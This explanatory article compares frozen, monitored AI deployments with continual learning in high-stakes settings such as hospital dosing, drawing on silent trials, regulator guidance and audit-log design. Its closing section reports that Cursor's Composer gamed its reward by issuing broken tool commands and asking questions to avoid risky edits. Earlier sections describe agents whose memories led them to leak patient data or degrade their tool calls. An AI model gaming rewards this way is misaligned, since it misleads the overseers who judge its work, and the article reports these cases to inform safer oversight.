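# Read-only monitoring and reporting as a baseline for learning AI systems in high-stakes use

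## What a read-only deployment is

A read-only deployment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system records what the system does and reports it to people, but nothing that happens in use changes how the system behaves. In a learning mode, experience from use does change the system's behaviour. The choice between the two matters most where a mistake is harmful or hard to undo, as in medicine. Learning is a real option because ordinary use already produces the feedback it would need, such as a doctor overriding a recommendation or a patient getting better or worse.

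An imaginary hospital group uses a system that recommends drug doses for 20,000 decisions a day. For each decision, the system takes in the patient's age, weight, kidney function, other medicines and recent blood results, and outputs a dose.

### Policy, update, reward and deployment

The system's policy is the rule that turns those inputs into a dose. In most modern systems, the policy is stored in the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), defines a policy as a mapping from the system's summary of its history to a probability for each possible action. An update is any change to that mapping.

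A reward is a number that scores what happened. The hospital might count +1 when the next blood test shows a drug level in the target range, and −10 when the patient's kidneys are damaged. The hospital could print this number in a monthly report without training on it. It becomes a training signal only when a learning rule uses it to choose an update. In the notation of Behdin and colleagues, a learning rule takes the whole history so far and returns either a policy or a probability for each of several policies. A read-only deployment is the special case where the rule returns the same policy whatever the history contains, even repeated disasters.

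The same paper defines deployment as the point when a trained policy enters its intended environment and makes real decisions. Behdin and colleagues call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it on release, and retrain it when its performance has slipped far enough. AlphaGo, for example, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a frozen policy.

Medical regulators call a frozen policy "locked". In its glossary of AI terms, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contrasts a locked model with a continual learning model, which has a defined process for changing its own behaviour. The same inputs may therefore give a different output before and after a change. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA said this makes regulation difficult because the output for a given patient may no longer be the one the agency cleared.

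### Three meanings of "read-only"

People use "read-only" for three different restrictions, and a system can be under one of them without the others.

In everyday computing, "read-only" means that a system cannot act on the world. A read-only dosing system, for example, would have no permission to place an order, set a pump or write in a patient's chart.

"Read-only" can also mean that the system cannot change its own policy, whether or not it is permitted to act. For example, a pump controller with a frozen policy would be read-only in this sense even if it delivered every dose unsupervised.

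"Read-only" can also mean that the monitor's findings are not used for training. The monitor is the software and people that watch the system, and its findings go only to reviewers. A vendor breaks this restriction if it uses a year of incident records as labelled examples to train its next model, even if the policy running on the wards did not change during that year.

The dispute about learning systems in high-stakes use is mainly about whether the policy may change and whether findings may be used in training. In either case, a hospital has to decide separately whether the system may act.

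*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested language-model agents, which are language models that can use external tools such as databases. In its "observe" setting, the study's monitoring layer was purely read-only. It logged every forbidden tool call and blocked none, and the model received exactly the same instructions and tool responses as it did with no monitor. A separate "enforce" setting blocked the calls.

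Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw that distinction more generally. They use "control" for measures that work before or during operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for measures that work through policy and governance or after the fact, including accident and near-miss reporting. They add that oversight can prevent harm only where some form of control can act on its conclusions. An overdose report arrives after the overdose, so a hospital that only records and reports still needs someone with the power to correct a dose or switch the system off.

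### From silent trial to continuous learning

Between a system that nobody listens to and one that rewrites itself all day there are several intermediate arrangements. For the dosing system they look like this:

| Mode | Who sees the recommended dose | What the log holds | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Evaluators only | The recommendation, the dose the doctor chose without it, the outcome | Nothing |
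| Frozen policy in use, with reports | Doctors and pharmacists | The recommendation, what the clinician did with it, the outcome, incident records | Nothing |
| Updates that people approve one by one | Doctors and pharmacists | All of that, plus each proposed update, its test results and who approved it | The policy, when a named person agrees |
| Automatic updates within approved limits | Doctors and pharmacists | All of that, plus every automatic update and the test it passed | The policy, inside limits that people set beforehand |
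| Unrestricted continuous learning | Doctors and pharmacists | Whatever the operator chooses to keep | Anything in the policy, at any time |

Hospitals already use silent trials before switching a system on. The software computes its 20,000 doses a day, but no prescriber sees them. This is safe, but it can't show how patients would have responded to the system's doses where they differ from the doctor's. If the doctor gave 1,000 mg where the system would have recommended 1,500 mg, the chart shows only what happened after the 1,000 mg dose.

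Once pharmacists see the recommendations and follow most of them, outcomes start to reflect the system's own doses, including any injuries those doses cause. An error that affects one decision in a thousand now spoils 20 decisions a day. It will continue at that rate until a person steps in, because a frozen policy can neither correct itself nor make itself worse.

Suppose next that the vendor trains a new candidate policy each quarter on the hospital's logs, and a committee of pharmacists compares it with the old one on stored cases before accepting or rejecting it. The policy is still frozen from day to day, but the vendor now uses the monitor's findings in training, so this is a learning mode, although a slow one that requires human approval.

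With automatic updates, the committee sets limits on changes instead of reviewing each one. For example, the system might be allowed to change the starting dose for any group of patients by up to 5 per cent a month, if each change first passes an update gate, a test that the learning system cannot alter. Larger changes still go to the committee. Regulators can review these limits in advance through a pre-approved change plan, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers.

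Unrestricted learning removes the gate. Cursor Tab, a commercial tool that suggests the next edit to programmers, shows how quickly updates can then follow. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and Behdin and colleagues report that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to go from releasing a model to collecting the data for the next update. At that pace the hospital would go through 12 to 16 policies a day, each responsible for about 1,250 to 1,670 doses. If kidney damage takes two days to appear in a blood test, the policy that caused it would be at least 24 versions old by then. This pace is workable for Cursor because a programmer rejects a bad suggestion within seconds.

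### What an incident record holds

An incident record has to let someone who was not there reconstruct the event. The following invented record from the dosing system is for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys when too much builds up in the blood.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 09:12 |
| Inputs, as the system received them | Age 71; weight 58 kg; creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) 80 µmol/L, sample of 12 March |
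| Policy version | Weights 4.2; instructions 17; guideline library of 1 March |
| Output | Vancomycin 1,000 mg every 12 hours |
| Human action | Pharmacist accepted without change, 09:15 |
| Outcome | 16 March: blood level 31 mg/L against a target of 10 to 20; kidney injury |

The date on the creatinine sample is the useful detail because it can show that the system used an old result. Suppose the laboratory had a newer result on the morning of the 14th, showing that the patient's kidneys were already failing, but a delay in the data feed kept it from the system. The dose was wrong for the patient, although it was reasonable given the inputs. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, argues that many failures of deployed AI happen this way, with information that the task depends on existing somewhere but not reaching the model in usable form. The remedy is to repair the feed. If the record contained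 only the dose and the injury, the policy would appear to be at fault, and a learning rule that trained on such a record would tend to lower doses for patients whose kidneys are fine.

A record is also worth little if someone can quietly edit it. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a layer that allows, blocks or sends for human review the actions an agent proposes. It stores the reasons for each decision, the evidence, the time and a fingerprint of the rules then in force, so that an auditor can rerun an old request under the old rules. The records form a chain. The system computes each record's fingerprint from the record's own text together with the fingerprint before it:

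h(i) = SHA256( h(i−1) ‖ R(i) )

R(i) is the i-th record, ‖ means "joined to", and SHA256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. If an old record is changed, every later fingerprint stops matching. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that an attacker with full control of the store could recompute the whole chain, so the latest fingerprint must be signed or stored safely elsewhere.

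### Frozen weights, changing behaviour

If the dosing system is a small network that takes in six numbers, freezing its weights freezes its behaviour. A language-model agent is harder to freeze because its output depends on both its weights and its context, which is all the text the model has at that moment, including instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and notes from earlier sessions. Qiu writes the model as P_θ(d | c), the probability of a decision d given a context c, where θ stands for the weights. Freezing the weights fixes θ, but c can still change.

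*Memento-Skills* (2026) builds an agent on exactly this gap. The agent's weights never change. It retrieves a written skill from a memory, acts on it, and rewrites the skill in the light of the result. Call the memory at time t M(t), and let μ be the rule that picks an item c from it in situation s. The probability that the whole agent takes action a is then

π(a | s) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M(t)) × p(a | s, c)

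where p is the frozen language model. Every time M(t) changes, π can change too, and π is the policy.

Memory can have a large effect on a frozen model's performance. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. The agent attempted each task four times and wrote itself a rule after every attempt. When told only whether it was right or wrong, Mistral Large reached 1.6 times the success rate of the same agent without memory. With corrections after failures, it reached 2.6 times. The three researchers work for a company that makes agent memory, and their feedback had no errors, whereas a hospital's would. In a second experiment, which is more relevant here, they took the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, switched off all writing to it, and let Mistral Large search it. Mistral's success rate rose 22 percentage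 points above its level without memory. Installing that memory changed no weights, but it was as much an update as installing a new model.

Memory can also push behaviour the other way. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) simulated an office assistant for a medical practice over about 4,000 routine interactions. In a typical failure, the assistant stores notes on one diabetic patient, then includes that patient's details in a reply to another diabetic patient who asks about medication. To separate the effect of memory from changes in the incoming mail, they paused the simulation every 200 interactions, copied the memory, and used the copy to run the same 40 test requests with writing to memory switched off. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory. With the memory designs that searched most widely, the violation rate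 rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 as history built up in this scenario and a similar university one. A design that kept only recent exchanges stayed mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. These figures don't estimate everyday risk, because the harder test set consisted of requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, but violations also increased, at lower rates, with randomly chosen requests.

Stored material can affect an agent's actions even when it is unrelated to the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) filled agents' memories with personal trivia that revealed a trait, such as a dislike of waiting, and then gave the agents professional tasks, some of them in healthcare. Across eight models, between 38 and 83 per cent of the critical settings in the agents' tool calls moved to a worse value, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral trivia.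 The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these figures are a worst case. If the dosing agent drifted in this way, a remark about a doctor's impatience in restaurants could lead it to cut a safety check short.

Spot checks can also miss the change, because it is not always gradual. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety held steady as its memory grew and then collapsed at round 60, so an inspection at round 50 would have found no decline.

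Instructions have the same power. When Cartagena and Teixeira changed only a closing passage in the agent's standing instructions, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call changed by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive of six models and by 57 in the most sensitive. Some agents can edit such instructions themselves, and undoing the edit may not undo its effects. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rewrote an agent's description of itself to favour quick, decisive answers, let it gather memories under that description, and then restored the original. A second model scored how strongly the quick style came through. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift persisted through the memories. The test used five tasks and one family of models, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence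 of how often.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on governing AI beyond the model itself, describes today's language models as largely static because retraining them on new tasks tends to erode old skills. This is true of the models, but an agent built around one can still change. FDA's criterion for a learning mode is whether the same inputs can give a different output after a change, and an agent that writes to its own memory meets it.

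### What has to stay fixed

For the hospital, a workable way to separate input from policy is to count whatever describes the present patient as input and whatever the system carries from one patient to the next as policy. The deployment is still read-only if today's blood result differs from yesterday's, but not if a note the agent wrote last week about another patient affects today's dose.

By that standard, the hospital has to keep unchanged the model's weights, the standing instructions, the memory, the document library, the rules for searching the memory and library, and the tools the agent can call. It also has to fix how much computation the model may use on each answer, since Goemans and colleagues count extra computation and better tools among the ways a system gains abilities without any change to the model. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the hospital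 has to fix the sampling settings too. A hospital that rents its model needs a contract that stops the vendor from replacing it without notice.

Some of these parts cannot stay fixed for long. A drug recall, for example, has to reach the guideline library the same day. These parts need version numbers instead. A person makes each change, the log records who made it and why, and every later record cites the new version. If the change came from outside, as a recall does, the deployment is still read-only. If a reviewer rewrote the guideline because of the vancomycin incident, the hospital has made a human-approved update and should log and test it as one.

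Memory is the hardest part to version, because an agent that keeps summarising its own notes gradually distorts them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends periodically checking the working memory against an unalterable log of the original events. A read-only deployment can take the simpler approach of Tablan's second experiment, which left search on and turned writing off. Qiu asks for separate audit trails for rolling back the model and rolling back stored material, and for incident records that name the passage, memory entry or update behind a harmful decision. Tallam's result makes the need clear, because a hospital that restores last month's instructions but keeps this month's memories has not restored last month's policy.

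### Three positions

The first position is that the hospital should freeze all of this, report what happens, and not train on what it finds until the oversight needed for learning exists. The second, held by Behdin and colleagues, is that a system should never stop learning from its reward if it keeps receiving a usable one and its world is too large and changeable for any finite training to cover. The third, which the FDA has put into regulatory form, is that a system may change after release if someone outside it has approved beforehand which changes it may make, how to test them and how far they may go.

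## The case for freezing the system and reporting

The argument for freezing the dosing system is that a hospital can find out how safe a version is if that version stays the same. While the system was learning from its patients, nobody could say with much confidence how safe the current version was. The argument holds even though a learning system might well recommend better doses within a year.

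### Test results belong to one version

Suppose the vendor tests version 4.2 of the dosing system on 50,000 stored cases, a safety team spends a month trying to make it recommend dangerous doses, and an outside body signs off on the results, all before the hospital switches it on. If an update later changes the weights, this evidence describes a system the hospital no longer uses. The new version may be just as safe, but the hospital knows this only if someone repeats the tests.

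Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of letting a deployed model learn is this loss of certification, rather than the computing time. After release, a model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to break it, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact file. The usual ways of writing new knowledge into the weights produce a different file, so the operator has to build the evidence again.

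Liu and colleagues also propose a partial remedy. Many models ship in a compressed form that stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. Rounding gives a whole range of nearby values the same code, much as 6.8 and 7.3 both round to 7. The method lets each weight move inside its own range and nowhere else. If ŵ is the stored value of a weight and M is a distance it can move without changing its code, the weight in use is

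w = ŵ + M × tanh(u)

where u is the quantity that training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so w stays in its range whatever the training does. Rounding the weights gives back the released file, and subtracting the update restores the released model exactly.

The file stays the same under this method, but the policy changes. Liu and colleagues state that they do not claim the release's validation carries over to the updated model. In one sequence of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 8.2 points after the first update. The method would make rollback much easier, because a hospital could return to its certified version at any moment. But while the update was switched on, the hospital would be running an uncertified version.

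The strength of this argument depends on how long retesting takes. If an automated test on stored cases takes an hour, having to repeat it matters little. But a review by human experts or a trial on a ward can take months, and a system that updated every day would have changed many times before the results were ready.

### Tracing, containing and auditing errors

Freezing also makes a rare fault easier to trace. Suppose a fault affects one in 10,000 dose recommendations. At 20,000 recommendations a day, a frozen system would produce about two faulty ones a day, or 60 a month, all from the same policy. Investigators could look for what the patients had in common, then rerun the system on the original inputs to confirm the cause.

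If the hospital replaced the policy 12 times a day instead, each version would make about 1,670 recommendations. The chance that a given version produced no case at all before its replacement would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,670 ≈ 0.85

If the fault stayed equally common, the hospital would still collect about 60 cases a month, but they would come from more than 50 different policies, so investigators could not assume that the cases shared a cause. Good logs would help by letting the hospital store and rerun every policy, but they would not provide more cases from each one.

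A frozen policy cannot learn the wrong lesson from an incident either. In the vancomycin case, a late laboratory result made a reasonable dose harmful. A system that trained on that record might start giving lower doses to patients with healthy kidneys. Some of those patients would get too little antibiotic to clear their infections, and the next round of training would use records from a policy that was already wrong. Repairing the data feed would end the original problem under a frozen policy, but a learning policy would keep giving the lower doses until someone reversed the update or enough new cases outweighed it.

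Feedback can correct errors as well as compound them, and quick, accurate feedback would often correct them. The argument for freezing is much stronger where feedback arrives late or is wrong about what caused a bad outcome, and both are common in medicine.

Freezing the policy also lets outsiders examine a fixed system. The vendor can publish a fingerprint of the whole system, computed the same way as those in the hospital's log. A regulator and a university team can then confirm that they are testing the same version and that it is the one running on the wards. If their results differ by more than chance, the cause must be in their tests, whereas if the system had changed between the two audits, they would also have to work out whether the change was responsible.

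### Keeping the option to learn later

Waiting can be the better choice even when learning seems likely to help, because a hospital that starts with a frozen policy can still switch learning on later, with its records intact. If it starts with learning instead, it can switch learning off but can't undo any injuries that happened in the meantime.

Suppose that learning, if it works, would prevent one injury a month for the next 24 months. There is also a 5 per cent chance that it goes wrong and causes 30 injuries before someone notices and switches it off for good. If the hospital starts now, the average number of injuries it prevents is

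0.95 × 24 − 0.05 × 30 = 21.3

If the hospital waits a month and by then knows whether learning would go wrong, the average is

0.95 × 23 = 21.85

Waiting comes out slightly ahead. More generally, if p is the chance of failure, H the harm from a failure and G the monthly gain from success, a month's wait pays when

p × H > (1 − p) × G

With the numbers above, that means any failure that would cause more than 19 injuries.

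This calculation assumes that the hospital finds out during the month whether learning would go wrong. If it finds out nothing, it gives up a month of benefit and then faces the same risk, so the average falls to 0.95 × 23 − 0.05 × 30 = 20.35. The frozen policy may also go out of date during the wait.

Reports on a frozen policy mostly show how that policy behaves. To find out how a learning system would behave, the hospital would have to train candidate versions on its records, keep them off the wards and test them on data from later patients. This setup is not read-only in the strictest sense, because the monitor's findings go into training, but no patient receives a dose from a policy that has learned. The option argument therefore supports freezing the system while someone tests learning in this way, but gives little support to freezing it without such tests.

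### Who already works this way

When the FDA finalised its guidance on planned changes in December 2024, MedTech Dive reported that AI medical devices on the US market were frozen. It added that Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, had told an advisory committee in November that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device. The FDA may have authorised one since then. The lack of authorised devices in 2024 also does not show that the agency had rejected any, because manufacturers may not have applied.

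A "locked" device could still be improved. By then the FDA had authorised change plans for a number of devices, which let their manufacturers release modified versions without a new application.

Aviation regulators have been more explicit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a system with a frozen policy "learned" AI and one that keeps changing in operation "learning" AI. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a manufacturer may record data from aircraft in service and use it to train a new version of a learned system. Each new version then goes through safety assurance, the work of showing that its risks are acceptable, and this limits how often the manufacturer can update the system.

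The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning system, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It warns that such a system may adapt in ways that make it less safe than it originally was. In 2024 it gave methods for assuring learning systems a lower priority and expected those methods to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years.

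Freezing a neural network does not make it easy to certify, however. Aviation engineers normally trace each detail of a design back to a requirement for the aircraft. The FAA points out that nobody can do this for the thousands of individual weights in a neural network. In 2024 it thought that internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, concludes that certification still needs significant advances. An auditor can therefore test a frozen network as a fixed object, but can't yet check it the way engineers check conventional software.

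EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article about the proposal, EASA said that it does not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments "at this stage". Developers must train models offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process. Organisations must define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for investigators. These requirements are very close to a read-only deployment with reports, although the specifications are still a proposal.

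The European agency, EASA, also limits what a frozen system may do. In its 2024 guidance for machine learning, it said it would initially accept systems trained on labelled examples only if their learned components stayed out of the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, where a failure would be most dangerous. It also called for data recording to monitor safety continuously and support accident investigations.

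In 2026, EASA opened a draft update of this guidance for comment. The draft extends the guidance to cover reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may not be present. Covering reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight, because developers can train a policy by trial and reward and then freeze it, as AlphaGo's developers did.

Regulators developed their methods for products with a fixed design, so those methods don't fit a policy that keeps changing. Their agreement is therefore not independent proof that learning systems are more dangerous, but their practice does give a manufacturer who wants approval soon a strong reason to start with a frozen system.

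### What a silent trial can establish

Hospitals can use a silent trial to gather evidence about a frozen system before it can affect anyone. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce CANAIRI, an international project developing guidance for these trials. They write that a trial can measure how the system performs on the hospital's own patients, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it fits into the working day. The hospital can also use the trial to choose the score at which a patient should count as high risk.

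*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The patients were infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine drains poorly. In some children the swelling resolves without treatment, while others need surgery. Doctors usually follow these children with ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also undergo tests that involve radiation and a catheter. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the ultrasound images whether a kidney was obstructed. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation to relieve the obstruction.

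The original data were 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. The team held back a random fifth of the data for testing, and the model had an AUROC of 0.90 on those scans. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on images from new clinic visits. The doctors did not see the predictions and treated the children as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model labelled all 523 scans as obstructed, although 387 of them were not. Because it labelled every scan as obstructed, it missed no child who needed surgery, and a report that counted only missed cases would have shown no errors.

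The team first suspected that the patients had changed. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks old rather than 61, and the right kidney accounted for 42 per cent of obstructed cases, compared with 36 per cent before. But when the team added the child's age and the side of the kidney to the model's inputs, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. Setting all the ages to zero raised it to 0.57, and doing the same for the side instead raised it to 0.54.

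The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, only some of them processed. Processing the new images the same way did not solve the problem. When the team also saved the results as JPEG files and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.84, with no new training data.

Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on the original scans plus those from the first silent trial, and ran a second silent trial. These are the results for the version that used images alone:

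| Test | Scans | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, before the correction | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with the format corrected | 523 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

Both the training data and the test scans changed between the last two rows, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from retraining. The final model still raised many false alarms. In the second trial, it flagged about 74 of the 75 obstructed scans but also about 305 of the 636 unobstructed ones. Only about one in five flagged scans came from a kidney that needed surgery.

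The Toronto trial is good evidence for investigating a failure before letting a system adapt to it. The researchers could keep the training data fixed and change one thing at a time until they found the fault. If the system had been adapting to the new images, it might have recovered some of its accuracy, and nobody would have had much reason to look at the file format.

It also exposes a weakness in the certification argument. The same model scored 0.90 in the laboratory and 0.50 in the clinic. Its score depended on the images as well as the weights, and freezing the weights did not keep the images the same. A hospital that relies on a certificate therefore has to check that its data still resemble the data used to certify the model.

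The Toronto team froze the model but still improved it by retraining it on data from the clinic, which is a form of learning from deployment. They tested the new version silently before any doctor used it. This testing took time. If every update needed a five-month trial like the first one, and the trials ran one after another, a hospital could install about two new versions a year.

### How strong the evidence is

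*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included 75 of the 891 articles it identified, covering studies published between 2015 and 2025. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for running silent trials, and wide variation in what researchers called them, why they ran them and what they reported. Most studies gave technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what clinicians had established on site about the patients, and those that did varied in how thoroughly they checked.

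The review appeared in *Nature Health*. In Adelaide University's February announcement, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, said that some of the trials had focused on measures that were not clinically useful. The Toronto result shows how that can happen. About four in five of the scans that the model flagged came from kidneys that did not need surgery, even though its AUROC of 0.92 sounds close to perfect.

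Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, told Adelaide University that she would like silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI. She also co-wrote both the review and the Toronto study, so the best-documented case and the campaign for more trials come partly from the same people. The published studies can't show how often silent trials prevent harm, because a hospital that drops a tool after poor results may never write about it. Still, the Toronto trial caught a complete failure at almost no risk to patients, and a hospital can see the value of checking for such failures without knowing how common they are.

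### Where silence and freezing stop helping

A silent trial cannot show how staff respond to the system's outputs, because the staff making the decisions never see them. Pharmacists might accept a dangerous dose because the system is usually right, or ignore a correct warning because they have seen too many false ones. The scoping review found relatively little discussion of how people interact with these systems. The Toronto team asked families for their views, and 68 per cent of the 44 who responded supported the use of AI in their care. Doctors on the team also expected the model to help them, but neither group had yet seen it influence a decision.

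Once doctors can see the predictions, even accuracy becomes harder to measure. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. If a high score persuaded a surgeon to operate on a kidney that would have recovered, the team would count that prediction as correct. The silent trial avoided this problem because surgeons could not see the predictions, but for the same reason it could not show whether using the model would make any child better off. Kwong and colleagues treat the silent trial as the second of three stages, after development and before a clinical evaluation in which the model influences care.

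That last stage brings back the risk of harm, even with a frozen policy. Kwong and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely adopted tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it was poor at identifying which patients would develop the condition. Freezing a model like that preserves its mistakes, so a hospital should agree before launch on a rule for when to switch the system off.

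## The case for letting deployed systems keep learning

A frozen policy repeats its mistakes even when the hospital's records show them. Behdin and colleagues think this wastes information the system could learn from.

### Measurable deployment

Their argument applies to what they call "measurable deployment", which has two conditions. First, the system cannot reach an optimal policy, because its network is too small to represent one or because there is too little time, data or computing power to find one. Second, a reward signal remains available after release. A checkers program that has solved the game fails the first condition, so further learning would not improve it. A dosing system probably meets it, because patients, illnesses and drugs combine in more ways than any training set could cover. Blood tests also give the hospital a delayed reward signal.

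Behdin and colleagues conclude that measurable deployment is a continual learning problem. They take their definition from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, who call a problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". Abel and colleagues treat every agent as searching through a set of policies, such as all the possible settings of a network's weights. Call that set B. An agent λ stops learning if, after some history h, there is a policy b in B for which

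λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′

An agent may reach a point after which it behaves exactly as one fixed policy would, whatever happens next. A problem is continual if none of the best agents ever reaches such a point.

In a small experiment, Abel and colleagues used an environment that switched at random between ten versions of a task, about once every 1,000 steps, without signalling the change to the agent. Each version had a different best policy. Over 250 runs, an agent that kept adjusting at a constant rate did better than one whose adjustments shrank to zero. They called this result "unsurprising", since they had built the environment so that no fixed policy could be best.

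Abel and colleagues prove that whether a problem counts as continual also depends on which policies are in B. Suppose resistance to an antibiotic rises every winter and falls every summer. If all the policies in B ignore the date, the best agent has to switch between them twice a year forever. If the policies can use the date as an input, one fixed policy can handle both seasons. Abel and colleagues reply that memory and computing power limit designers' choice of B. Still, a hospital can sometimes deal with a changing world by giving a frozen policy more information.

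### How the world changes after release

Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why a policy that was good at release may not stay good.

The system's own actions can change its surroundings. For example, a recommendation system can keep suggesting certain content until its users' tastes change. Similarly, a dosing system that favours one antibiotic could increase bacterial resistance to it.

A deployed system's surroundings also change for outside reasons, such as the seasons, ageing equipment or new regulations. Even a factory robot that repeats one movement all day becomes less accurate as its joints wear. In the hospital, a new laboratory analyser might give slightly different readings from the old one.

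People may also change the goal. A hospital could decide that avoiding kidney damage should count more than clearing an infection quickly, which would change the reward even though the patients are the same.

Finally, the system will encounter situations that its training did not include. The most dangerous are rare events with very bad outcomes, which it may treat as impossible because it has never encountered one.

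All four give good reason to expect that someone will eventually have to change the policy, but they don't all favour a system that changes itself. When a hospital changes its goal, its staff know the date of the change and can order a new version. Rare disasters provide very few examples to learn from, and the first one has already harmed somebody by the time the system can learn from it. Continual learning is most clearly useful when conditions change often and the changes quickly affect the reward without people noticing them.

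### The rusting pendulum

Behdin and colleagues built a small simulation of exactly that case. A rod hangs from a hinge, and the agent has to swing it upright and balance it by applying a turning force. At each step the reward is

r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001A²)

where θ is the rod's angle from upright, ω is its speed of rotation and A is the force applied. The best possible reward is 0, for a rod that stands still and upright with no force on it.

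The researchers imitated rust by adding friction that slows the rod by b × ω and making b grow roughly with the square of time. The agent could observe the rod's position and speed but not the friction. A policy learned while the hinge was clean therefore pushes too weakly later.

One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers copied its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies did as well as the learner once it had mastered the task. On a pendulum that rusted, the copies got worse as friction built up, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

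The researchers kept taking new copies, so the experiment also shows that periodic updates can be too slow. But they chose both the speed of the rust and the time between copies, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. They also note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. The frozen copies were snapshots of a policy that was still adapting, and a policy trained in advance on many levels of friction, or given a friction reading, might have coped better. The learner received an exact reward at every step, so the experiment shows that a learner can follow a gradual change when feedback is immediate and correct. It does not test whether learning is safe, because dropping the rod harmed nobody.

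### Cursor's live training

Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion tool, is one of the paper's two main industrial cases. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its reward with a simplified example. The system scores 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is

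0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training on this reward pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training method lets the model vary its suggestions at random, then makes the successful ones more likely. It needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update to users before calculating the next one. For this reason, Cursor keeps each cycle to two hours or less.

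Jain reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous model and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new one would make 79, and users would again accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70. The improvement comes almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. Cursor compared the new model with its predecessor, so the figures don't show how much better it did than the same model would have with occasional retraining.

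In March 2026, Cursor described using live training for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version about every five hours. They test each version first and release it only if it has not become significantly worse, so Composer has an update gate, although a very fast one. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

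Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases in which Composer raised its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool command, so Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative score. Cursor stopped this by counting those attempts as failures. Composer also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Uncorrected, it would have ended up editing far less. Cursor's staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

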